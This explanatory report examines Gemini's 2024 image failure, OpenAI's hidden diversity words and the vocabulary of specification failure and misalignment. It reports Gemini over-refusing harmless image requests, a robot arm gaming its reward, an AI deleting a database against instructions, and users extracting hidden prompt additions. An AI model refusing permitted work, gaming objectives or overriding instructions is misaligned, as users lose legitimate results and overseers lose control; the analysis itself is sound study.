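# Google Gemini's 2024 image generation failure: malfunction, misalignment or neither

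## Image generators, instructions and the words for failure

In February 2024 Gemini, Google's chatbot, drew Nazi-era German soldiers and medieval British kings as people of various races, and it turned down some requests for pictures of white people. How to classify the episode is disputed, because the software seems to have done roughly what Google told it to. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had made no exception for cases where that was absurd.

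### From request to picture

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage word by word. In early 2024, Gemini's language model passed image requests to a separate text-to-image model, which Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) identified as Imagen 2 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

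Imagen 2 is a diffusion model. It starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to matching the prompt. It learned how words and pictures go together from a large collection of captioned images. According to Google DeepMind's page *Imagen 2*, the developers added further description to those captions to help the model handle a wider variety of requests.

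Most people type short requests, though, which leave many details of the picture open. Many systems therefore use a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or alters the user's request before the image model receives it. *Use prompt rewriter*, Google Cloud's manual for a tool it offers to software developers, gives an example. The user asks for an oil painting, in the style of Van Gogh, of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewriter turns this into a full paragraph, adding details the user did not ask for: a tailored tuxedo, a crisp white shirt, a bow tie and a background of blue, yellow and green. For a second picture from the same request, it writes a different paragraph, this time adding a black jacket.

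The rewriter is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, and Google warns that turning it off may make the images worse and less like what the user asked for. The service returns the rewritten text only when the original request has fewer than 30 words, so users who write longer requests can't see what the image model received. These details describe a cloud product and later versions of Imagen, so they show how the mechanism works in general but don't establish what the Gemini app was running in February 2024.

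The raccoon's bow tie is harmless, but a request for "a person walking a dog" leaves the person's age, sex and race just as open as the raccoon's outfit. If the rewriter adds nothing, the image model defaults to whatever was common in its training pictures. If the rewriter adds a word describing the person, the picture will usually match it. A developer who dislikes the default can therefore change it by giving the rewriter a diversity instruction, this report's term for a hidden direction to vary the race or gender of people in generated pictures.

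Google DeepMind describes safety checks on Imagen 2's training data, incoming prompts and generated images, meant to stop violent or sexually explicit images and pictures of named individuals. The language model can decline a request before any image is generated, a filter can block the prompt, or a filter can discard the finished image, and the user may find it hard to tell which happened. Over-refusal is the usual word for declining a harmless request because the system wrongly treats it as sensitive.

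### Where a developer can put an instruction

The most visible place to give a model instructions is the system prompt. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) explains the term as written instructions, in ordinary language, that tell a model how to behave. The developer writes the text once, and the model receives it along with whatever the user types. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so a sentence deleted from it has no effect from the next request on.

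In fine-tuning, by contrast, a developer takes a model that has already learned general skills and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Google DeepMind mentions an art project in which four artists fine-tuned Imagen 2 on their own work so that it would illustrate *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in their styles. The model learned the styles from the examples, so nobody had to describe them in words.

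Training examples can also contain patterns that nobody intended. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, describes a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired. Because past hiring had favoured men, the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers took several months to discover this.

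A model trained on any set of examples also has a training objective, a mathematical expression that scores how well it is doing. In the form Rudner and Toner describe, the score is high when the model performs badly, and training adjusts the parameters little by little to lower it. When developers use a "reward" instead, training raises the score. The objective can be based on human judgments rather than a handwritten formula. In one experiment they cite, people compared pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these choices, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had defined one. Google DeepMind used human preferences in a similar way for Imagen 2. It trained a separate model on people's preferences for good lighting, framing and sharpness, scored every training image with it, and gave more weight to the images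 with better scores.

The distinction between fine-tuning and the training objective is blurry, because fine-tuning also minimises an objective, often just the distance between the model's output and the examples. A system prompt is much more clearly distinct from both, and this matters to the Gemini case in two ways.

Anyone who obtains a system prompt can compare it with what the system did. A tendency that came from training has no such text behind it, so an outsider has to infer its cause from behaviour and may get it wrong. The training examples may have been bad, or the model may have generalised wrongly from good ones.

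Some of the words for AI failure, especially "outer misalignment", began as claims about training objectives, and it isn't obvious that they apply to a sentence in a prompt. The public record doesn't make clear whether Gemini's behavior came from training or from such a sentence. Raghavan wrote of "our tuning", which sounds like training but can loosely mean any adjustment. Ars Technica reported that the system seemed to be inserting words such as "South Asian" into requests, which would mean the instruction was in the step that rewrites them.

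### What the developer wants, builds and gets

In 2018 the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a post called *Building safe artificial intelligence* that offers a way to describe such cases wherever the instruction is located. Its central term is specification, a statement of what a system should do, which can be a written instruction, a set of training examples or a training objective. The post distinguishes three kinds. The ideal specification is a full and correct description of what the developer wants, and it is usually hypothetical because nobody manages to write it down. The design specification is the one the developer builds into the system. The revealed specification is the one that matches how the system behaves.

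Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped in the street. Its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects, and it had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. The ideal specification would be along the lines of "avoid hitting anything that matters, and otherwise keep moving", but the programmers' design specification was closer to "avoid moving objects". The revealed specification matched the design specification very well, but the car still blocked traffic.

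*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a different kind of case as an example of minor trouble with AI systems. An AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. The instruction was sound, but the behaviour departed from it. Under the DeepMind scheme, the car has a gap between ideal and design, which the scheme calls a design problem, while the deleted database is a case of a gap between design and behaviour. This account will use "specification failure" for wrong behaviour that, like the car's, arises because the design specification departs from the ideal one.

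Engineers make nearly the same distinction with an older pair of terms, verification and validation. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document that more than 100 participants discussed at a conference in May 2026, explains verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Verification compares the system with its specification. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Sadigh's car would fail validation on any windy day, even though it might well pass verification.

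None of this settles what the developer's ideal specification was in a particular case. The scheme treats "what the developer wants" as a single thing, but a large company may want several things at once, or find out what it wanted only after seeing the result.

### Malfunction, misalignment and gaming

A malfunction is a failure of a system to do what it is supposed to do, but "supposed" can refer to the system's written design or to the purpose it was meant to serve. A machine that faithfully follows a bad blueprint is working in the first sense and has malfunctioned in the second. Official usage only helps a little. The Singapore document uses "malfunctions" several times but does not define it in its glossary. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report counts both plain unreliability and a possible loss of control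 over AI as malfunctions.

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the objective developers train a system on and what they want. Amazon's résumé tool is a clear example, because the training rewarded resemblance to past hires while the company wanted strong candidates. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and the goal the system learns.

Both terms go back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates the inner kind with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same score, so training doesn't distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head competently for the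 red objects. The objective was fine, but the agent learned a different one that had coincided with it during training.

Hubinger and colleagues define the terms more narrowly than people use them in everyday language. The "outer" problem is a gap between the specified loss function, or training objective, and the programmers' intentions. The "inner" problem arises only for a model that itself searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some internal goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that many trained systems don't search this way, and compare them to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, without pursuing any goal.

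Later writers have drawn these distinctions less strictly or in different places. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead uses "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization" for a similar pair of problems, and says that one system can have both at once. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that harm would follow, they call it a mistake.

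Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without producing the intended result. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. Lifting and placing a block is fairly hard, so the arm flipped the red block over, which raised the underside and earned the reward. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification and find no flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that the flip is a good sign for someone who only wants to test learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a clever way to get a high score.

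Gaming is a narrower idea than specification failure. The robot arm exploited an easier route to the reward that its designers had overlooked. Sadigh's car applied a rule in a situation that the people who wrote it had not thought about, but it found no shortcut and gained nothing by stopping.

Gemini's image failure can be classified in three ways. Gemini may have malfunctioned, in the sense that it was meant to draw what people asked for and drew something else. It may have been a case of outer misalignment, in which what Google trained into the system differed from what Google wanted. Or it may have been neither, if the software worked and its objective was sound, but people at Google gave it a bad instruction, which it followed. The first two answers are compatible, since someone who judges machines by their purpose can accept both.

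## OpenAI's hidden diversity words, 2022

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a diversity instruction to its image generator DALL·E 2 in July 2022, nineteen months before the trouble with Google's Gemini, which also had one. OpenAI published the condition that triggered its instruction, so it is fairly easy to see what such an instruction is for and how it works.

### What image models draw by default

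OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Like other image models, it defaulted to whatever was common in its training data.

A developer can accidentally strengthen such defaults, as OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. OpenAI used automatic filters to remove violent and sexual images before training, and tested their effect on an earlier image model called GLIDE. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced images of almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters were themselves biased.

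OpenAI corrected for this by giving some images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a collection with equal numbers of photos of each. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. Weighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their unfiltered values, but it only corrected for the filters' effects. OpenAI called bias in the original data a difficult problem that it was still studying. Its list of DALL·E 2's risks used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias, according to a 2022 article in the AI Incident Database.

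In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) measured how strong these defaults were in the open image model Stable Diffusion. They gave it the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 pictures for each. Using photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, they computed an average for each group and matched every generated face to the nearest one. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real software developers in the US. Every generated flight attendant, nurse and housekeeper was female.

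The web images used to train the model may already have been more lopsided than the workforce, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the model added to the imbalance. The model also sometimes reversed a real difference instead of exaggerating it. White people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs, but Stable Diffusion made most of its cooks non-white and most of its chefs white.

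*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison, covering 146 occupations. It used another program to caption the pictures, then counted the gendered words. Women accounted for 38% of the gendered captions for one version of Stable Diffusion and 33% for the next, although they made up 47% of workers in those occupations. Newer models have improved in part. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight openly available models and found that all but the oldest drew men and women in fairly balanced numbers but still did badly on racial diversity.

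### The rule of July 2022

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, aimed at making pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It would apply when a prompt described a person but did "not specify race or gender", as in OpenAI's example, "firefighter". Two days later, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) repeated the condition with "CEO" as the example. OpenAI didn't tell users in either post what the technique was.

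Users worked this out almost at once by asking for a picture of a sign, or of someone holding one, and leaving the sign's wording unfinished. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that the signs in the resulting images had words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian" on them. Image models of that period rarely drew readable text unless it was in the prompt, and the users hadn't typed these words. The obvious explanation was that OpenAI's system had added them to the end of the request, and the image model had treated them as the text for the sign.

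According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), an OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company added a race and a gender to prompts it considered "underspecified", "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

The rule fits in two lines. Let x be the user's prompt, and let w be one or more words for race or gender, drawn at random:

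*If x describes a person and names no race or gender, send x + w to the image model.*
*Otherwise, send x.*

The prompt "a firefighter" describes a person without naming a race or gender, so the system draws some words, perhaps "Asian woman", and the image model receives "a firefighter Asian woman". Another draw might add "Black man". DALL·E 2 returned four pictures for each request. If the system drew the words separately for each picture, and half the draws were female, a user would get four men only one time in sixteen. OpenAI didn't publish details at this level, but the example illustrates how random words can make all-male sets uncommon, even if the model pictures firefighters as men by default.

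The rule does what OpenAI wanted here because the person who typed "a firefighter" left race and gender open. Firefighters can be of any race or gender, so whichever words the system picks, the picture still shows what the user asked for. In DeepMind's terms, the design specification and the ideal specification agree. But the published condition treats an unstated race as an open one, and users sometimes leave race out because the subject already settles it. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much this reduces the factual accuracy of historical pictures.

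OpenAI's wording also has a smaller ambiguity. "A female firefighter" specifies a gender but no race. On a strict reading, the prompt doesn't meet the condition, so the system adds nothing and the model draws the race it usually gives firefighters. OpenAI may have meant to fill in whichever attribute was missing, but it didn't say so.

### How well it worked

OpenAI reported that after the change users were "12x more likely" to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds. The figure comes from an internal evaluation, and OpenAI gave neither the number of users nor the share who said so beforehand. If the figure is a ratio of two shares, the earlier share was at most about 8%, so the share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or from 1% to 12%. OpenAI published no matching figure for whether the images still suited the requests, which would have helped show whether the rule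 was applied too often.

The outside evidence is mixed. When Bianchi and colleagues gave DALL·E prompts that mentioned occupations, it produced people with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, but they presented examples rather than counts. Luccioni and colleagues found DALL·E 2 the least diverse of the three systems they compared. Only about 20% of its gendered captions mentioned a woman. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, an average of 22% of workers were Black, but 4.5% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into the groups that the researchers associated with the word "Black".

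This is hard to reconcile with the published rule. "Photo portrait of a clerk" describes a person and names no race or gender, and weights based on the world's population should have made about half the clerks women. Luccioni and colleagues did their work in early 2023, after the change, but they used DALL·E 2 through its API, which connects it to other software, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI was altering prompts there. It may not have been. The system may also have added words less often than the announcement implied, since Offert and Phan also report that only some prompts received them.

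Words added to a prompt have limited effect even when the image model receives them. Bianchi and colleagues tried adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for Stable Diffusion. The images of software developers and flight attendants became more varied, but "terrorist" still produced faces with stereotypically Middle Eastern features. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, because the model's association between poverty and dark skin overrode the word "white".

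Other stereotypes fell outside the rule. When asked for an African man standing next to a house, DALL·E produced a simpler and more worn-down house than when asked for an American man. Both prompts already identify the man, and adding another word to describe him wouldn't correct the stereotype in the house. Offert and Phan fairly described OpenAI's technique when they wrote that it "did not fix the model but the user". It changed the request the image model received but left all the model's old associations in place.

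### DALL·E 3 and the rewritten prompt

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, it had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, add diversity words while rewriting the prompts users typed into ChatGPT. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's document on the system's risks and safeguards, describes this process.

In an early trial with a small number of users, the pictures of people had been mostly white, young and female. The default to white people was familiar, but researchers had found that DALL·E 2 defaulted to men, so continuing to add women would have made the new imbalance worse. OpenAI instead tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe more diverse people. It called a prompt "grounded" if it was specific enough to determine what the picture should show, and had ChatGPT add detail only to prompts that weren't.

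The condition is much like the one from 2022, but now a language model, given the whole request, applied it and worked the additions into a full description. In principle, a language model can recognise that a request concerns a particular place or period and take that into account, if instructed to.

Rewriting prompts can also add details that make no sense. OpenAI warned that it may change a prompt's meaning or not match what the user prefers. It also described trouble with "over-grounding", especially in early versions. One of its examples is a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes. The rewriter placed a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Even a sensible addition could have side effects. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park also changed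 the scenery behind him.

OpenAI compared several versions of the rewriter and scored how closely each followed the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The rewriter scored 60.8 with untuned instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones. Passing the result through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 over higher-scoring ones, citing trade-offs with speed, performance and user experience. The diversity instruction in the released product was therefore part of a system prompt. OpenAI gave no separate figure for how often the rewriter added human details where they didn't belong.

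Traces of the instruction still appeared in late 2023. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* records that some DALL·E 3 pictures, including one of Homer Simpson, contained the phrase "ethnically ambiguous" as visible text. The unfinished signs of 2022 had exposed DALL·E 2's hidden words in a similar way. The rewriter also treated similar requests differently. When researchers for Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* requested "a group of rich people", slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed varied skin tones. When they requested just "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, although that request leaves race just as open.

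### Why few people noticed

Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's technique produced some awkward pictures at first, and that the reaction was muted because OpenAI was a fairly small company in a new field. The user numbers support this explanation. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI said that its first preview group that spring had 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, and that 1,000 more people joined each week from April. OpenAI had not yet begun inviting the million people on its waiting list when it switched on the diversity technique. By September it had about 1.5 million users.

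The kind of picture probably mattered too. A stray word on a sign is funny, and a firefighter of an unexpected race or gender doesn't contradict anything the viewer knows. OpenAI also rejected requests for likenesses of public figures, including prominent politicians, and its content policy banned political images. These rules would have blocked some of the requests most likely to cause controversy.

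The critics who spoke up in 2022 had other complaints. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that secrecy about how companies build these models makes it hard for the public to judge them. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the fix a "sticking plaster" that made the system look less biased without addressing the social causes. Offert and Phan thought it mainly served OpenAI's commercial interests. All of them wanted a deeper change than a few added words, and none of these objections was that the words made pictures false.

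According to Ars Technica, by early 2024 OpenAI had refined its instructions enough to include diversity deliberately while mostly avoiding the kind of picture that got Google into trouble. This took time and repeated attempts, and Google was likely to go through the same trial and error in front of a much larger public.

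## Gemini's historical pictures, February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot at the start of February 2024, days before renaming it from Bard to Gemini. By February 22 it had stopped the chatbot from generating any pictures of people. Over the next two weeks Google's executives explained what had gone wrong in the pictures, and their accounts mostly agree. They said very little about the software that produced the pictures, so outsiders have had to rely on users' experiments and one anonymous account.

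### From launch to pause

The first complaints came within about a week. According to Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024), a Reddit user asked Gemini on February 9 for a photo of a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got what they described as an Indian woman with dyed hair. DALL·E drew a white woman from the same request.

The complaints reached a large audience on February 19, when a former Google employee, Debarghya Das, wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". Das attached pictures that Gemini had made of Australian, American, British and German women, most of them women of colour. The next day people turned to historical subjects. One user's post about asking for a pope drew 18 million views. Another user asked for a couple in Germany in 1820 and got what the user described as a Native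 American man and an Indian woman. Users then posted pictures of Vikings, American founders and German soldiers of 1943. Ars Technica reported that one widely shared set of medieval British kings came from a prompt asking for a "historically accurate depiction".

Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, published on February 21, reported inconsistent results. A request for the Founding Fathers returned almost only white men, although other users had posted images of founders of several races. A request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. Gemini wouldn't draw German soldiers of the Nazi period on a desktop computer, but when a colleague of Robertson's used a phone to ask for "a German soldier from 1943", it returned illustrations of what looked like a white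 man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

That afternoon Google said it was generally good that Gemini drew a wide range of people, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next morning, Thursday February 22, Google paused the generation of people and promised an improved version soon. By then the dispute was political as well as technical. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) listed Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, among the critics calling Google "woke".

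Raghavan's explanation appeared on Friday, February 23. On Monday, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an audience at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the tool had not been "working the way we intended" (The Express Tribune, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*). He hoped to have it back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks".

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on Tuesday evening about Gemini's text answers as well as its pictures. *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024) printed the memo in full. Pichai wrote that some responses had offended users and shown bias, but he didn't give a technical cause. He promised changes to Google's structure, product guidelines and launch process, and more testing before release.

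Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter at a gathering in San Francisco in early March. He said that Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation" and blamed the mistake mostly on "not thorough testing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. He also said that Gemini should now be at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. That figure presumably describes text answers, since Google had switched off pictures of people.

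Estimates of how much Google's shareholders lost depend on the dates chosen. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the fall in the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $90 billion. Solana, in the Pirate Wires article *Google's Culture of Fear*, put it at over $70 billion for a company worth $1.7 trillion. Those estimates imply a drop of roughly 4% to 5%. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Gemini Incident Continues* that on Monday, February 26, after the shares had fallen, they were down only 1.5% over five days, which is closer to $25 billion. Mowshowitz concluded that investors didn't think the incident was a big deal.

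### The first of Google's two causes

Raghavan named two causes. The first was that Google's "tuning to ensure that Gemini showed a range of people" had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The second was that the model had become too cautious, which led it to refuse some requests.

The first cause was that Google aimed to show a range of people but left out an exception. Raghavan still defended the aim, saying that Google has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people. The exception applies when a user names a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or asks for people in a particular cultural or historical context. The picture should then accurately reflect the request.

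This is about as close as Google came to writing down its ideal specification, and it did so after the event. Jack Krawczyk, who managed the product, had drawn the same distinction on X two days earlier. He wrote that Google would keep designing for its global users when a prompt was open-ended, but that "historical contexts have more nuance to them". He promised to "further tune" the system and called this part of the alignment process. In Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024), Hassabis, the Google DeepMind chief, described a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly".

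Raghavan also warns in his post that all large language models hallucinate, meaning that they sometimes state things that are false. Gemini surely did so too, but hallucination is a poor description of the soldier pictures, because a model that hallucinates fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. A model trained on captioned photographs would be unlikely to depict a German soldier of 1943 as Black, and Gemini did so only because something pushed it in that direction.

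Brin's remark about testing addresses a separate question, why Google failed to notice the problem. The requests that embarrassed Google were short and ordinary, and users needed no special trick to find them. Mowshowitz called Raghavan's explanation "highly disingenuous", partly because it didn't explain how Google could have been unaware of the problem. Dave Willner, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI, was more forgiving. In Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, he said that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, and that the people doing it at Google probably "weren't given resources" to do it "correctly in the time available".

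### Evidence of a hidden rewriter

Google never publicly described the mechanism beyond the word "tuning", which journalists interpreted differently. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reported it as "fine-tuned". Albergotti also blamed errors in fine-tuning, but he added "software guardrails" on top of the model as another cause, which would be separate from fine-tuning.

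Raghavan wrote that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying AI models. That suggests the fault lay in something Google had built around its image model, Imagen 2. A prompt rewriter would fit that description well, but his statement doesn't establish that there was one.

The text that Gemini showed to everybody is better evidence. Know Your Meme collected captions in which Gemini offered "diverse" American revolutionaries, British royalty and soldiers from Oliver Cromwell's army, although the users had asked only for revolutionaries, royalty and a soldier. Gemini also described Robertson's senators as "diverse". An image model produces only pictures, so the word must have come from the language model that handled the conversation.

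A user asked Gemini for a picture of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of computer chips. Gemini declined to draw them and instead offered a written description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had not mentioned ethnicity or gender. The most likely explanation is that the language model received an instruction about ethnicity and gender along with the user's request and treated both as the user's words. The description had the correct number of founders, eight, but gave them a balance of genders, although all eight were men. So the language model had at least some of the relevant history available and still produced a false description.

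About two weeks before the pause, when most of the public hadn't yet heard of the problem, Peter Gostev posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal the text it used when generating images. According to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, Gostev observed that Google's changes to a user's prompt explicitly added different ethnicities.

An engineer, Alex Younger, later asked Gemini for a portrait of leprechauns, then asked whether anything else had been added to the prompt. After some prodding, Gemini answered that it had added words such as "diverse" or "inclusive", ethnicities such as "South Asian" and "Black", and genders such as "female" and "non-binary". The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can’t Get Any Worse, It Does*, an opinion piece very hostile to Google, includes the exchange and treats it as incontrovertible proof.

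This evidence isn't that strong. A language model asked about its hidden instructions may repeat them accurately or make up an answer that suits the question, and Younger's question suggested the answer. Gostev's finding deserves more weight because it came before the controversy and concerned the text of actual prompts. Users also reported that the unfinished signs that had exposed DALL·E 2's added words in 2022 worked on Gemini, and such signs are better evidence than a chatbot's description of itself.

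Ars Technica's inference that Gemini "seems to" insert terms into requests is sensible but not fully independent of these reports. Ars Technica cites an unnamed person on X who had got Gemini to describe the system, and its examples of inserted terms, "South Asian" and "non-binary", both appear in Younger's exchange. The exchange it cites may well be Younger's.

Other outlets made the claim without hedging. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* described the chatbot as taking a request, adding its own interpretation and sending the result to Imagen 2. Platformer said that Gemini rewrote prompts to bring in more diversity, and advertised a podcast interview in which Hassabis would discuss why. Nobody at Google seems to have disputed this description. The captions, the Fairchild reply and the extractions make it very likely that a language model was adding demographic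 words to requests, but there is little evidence in them of how Google got it to do so.

### The Pirate Wires account

Solana gave the only detailed description of how the system worked, attributing it to unnamed people close to the project. In this account, the main Gemini model detected requests for pictures and sent them to a smaller language model that only rewrote prompts. Google had reportedly trained the smaller model with LoRA on synthetic data, which a third language model had generated using a "preamble" about diversity several pages long.

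LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a grid W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner grids, B and A:

*W′ = W + BA*

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The method suits a developer who wants to train a small model to do one thing, such as rewriting requests in a certain way.

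Synthetic data are examples written by a model rather than by people. Here, each example is presumably a plain request paired with a rewritten version. The third model reads the preamble and writes many such pairs. The small model then trains on them until it can produce similar rewrites without the preamble. Solana doesn't say why Google worked this way, but cost is one plausible reason, since a model that has to read several pages of instructions before every picture is slow and expensive to run.

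In this account, fine-tuning taught the rewriter to insert words, which would explain both Google's talk of tuning and the users' evidence of inserted words. The rewriter also resembles the one that Google documents for its cloud customers, and an outsider would find such specific details hard to invent.

But it rests on a single, strongly partisan outlet. Solana writes of a "lunatic DEI architecture" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion), and the article is mainly an attack on Google's management and culture. It gives no source for the technical description and quotes none of the preamble. The captions and extractions support the existence of a rewriter, but not the details about LoRA, synthetic data or the preamble's length, which could be broadly right but inexact.

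People close to the project also told Solana that the Gemini team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before launch, and knew that the diversity machinery made even harmless results worse. This claim would matter more than the article's first if it were true, and it is hard to reconcile with Brin's explanation. If the team knew, then someone's testing had found the problem, and the failure was the decision to launch anyway. Both accounts could be partly true, for instance if the team knew that the rewriter overdid diversity in general but hadn't tested it on historical prompts. No named witness or published document supports the claim about the warning, so it is best treated as an allegation.

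### A German soldier in the pipeline

Suppose the account is roughly right and a user asks for an illustration of a 1943 German soldier, the request behind one of the best-known sets of pictures.

The main model recognises a request for a picture and passes it to the rewriter. In Solana's example, the rewriter turns "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, including one for a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls, one for an African American woman holding a wrench and one for a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Nobody has published the rewritten text for the soldier request, but the same treatment would give something like "a Black German soldier in 1943, in uniform" and "an Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943".

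These prompts then go through a safety check, which according to Solana looks for things such as self-harm, children and images of real people. The soldier prompts pass because they name no real person and describe no violence. Imagen 2 then draws each one. The words "German soldier" and "1943" produce the uniform and helmet, and the added words produce the face and build. This is an ordinary task for an image model. The combination probably never appeared in its training photographs, but one of the main uses of such a model is to combine things that don't occur together, such as a raccoon and a top hat.

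A second safety check examines the finished pictures for the same kinds of content, and the app then returns them to the user. Robertson's colleague received a set with a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, as one would expect from this process.

None of the checks Solana describes tests for historical accuracy, and no later step can remove the words the rewriter adds. The request for a mechanic goes through the same steps, and the result is fine.

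### The missing condition

Google didn't publish its condition, but a rule like OpenAI's for DALL·E 2 accounts for most of the historical pictures. That rule depends on whether the request states a race, so it doesn't distinguish the mechanic from the soldier. The rule that Raghavan described afterwards depends on whether the request or its context determines the race, even if no word states it.

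For three requests, two of them close to Raghavan's own examples, the rules compare as follows.

| Request | Is race stated? | Is race fixed? | Simple rule | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | No | No | Vary | Vary |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Yes | Yes | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| A 1943 German soldier | No | Yes | Vary | Leave alone |

Let S be the set of requests that state a race, and F the set of requests that determine one, either by stating it or through context. Everything in S is therefore also in F. The simple rule adds words to every request outside S, while the ideal rule adds them only to requests outside F. The rules differ exactly on the requests in F but not in S, where the context determines the race but the request doesn't state it. The requests for soldiers, Vikings and founders are all in this group.

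This also explains why such a rule can look good in testing. A tester thinking about fairness will try doctors, chief executives and people walking dogs, and the rules give the same result for all of these. A tester checking that the system follows explicit requests will try a white veterinarian, and the results again match. The fault appears only when someone asks for a group whose racial make-up is common knowledge, such as Vikings, and people rarely specify race in those requests.

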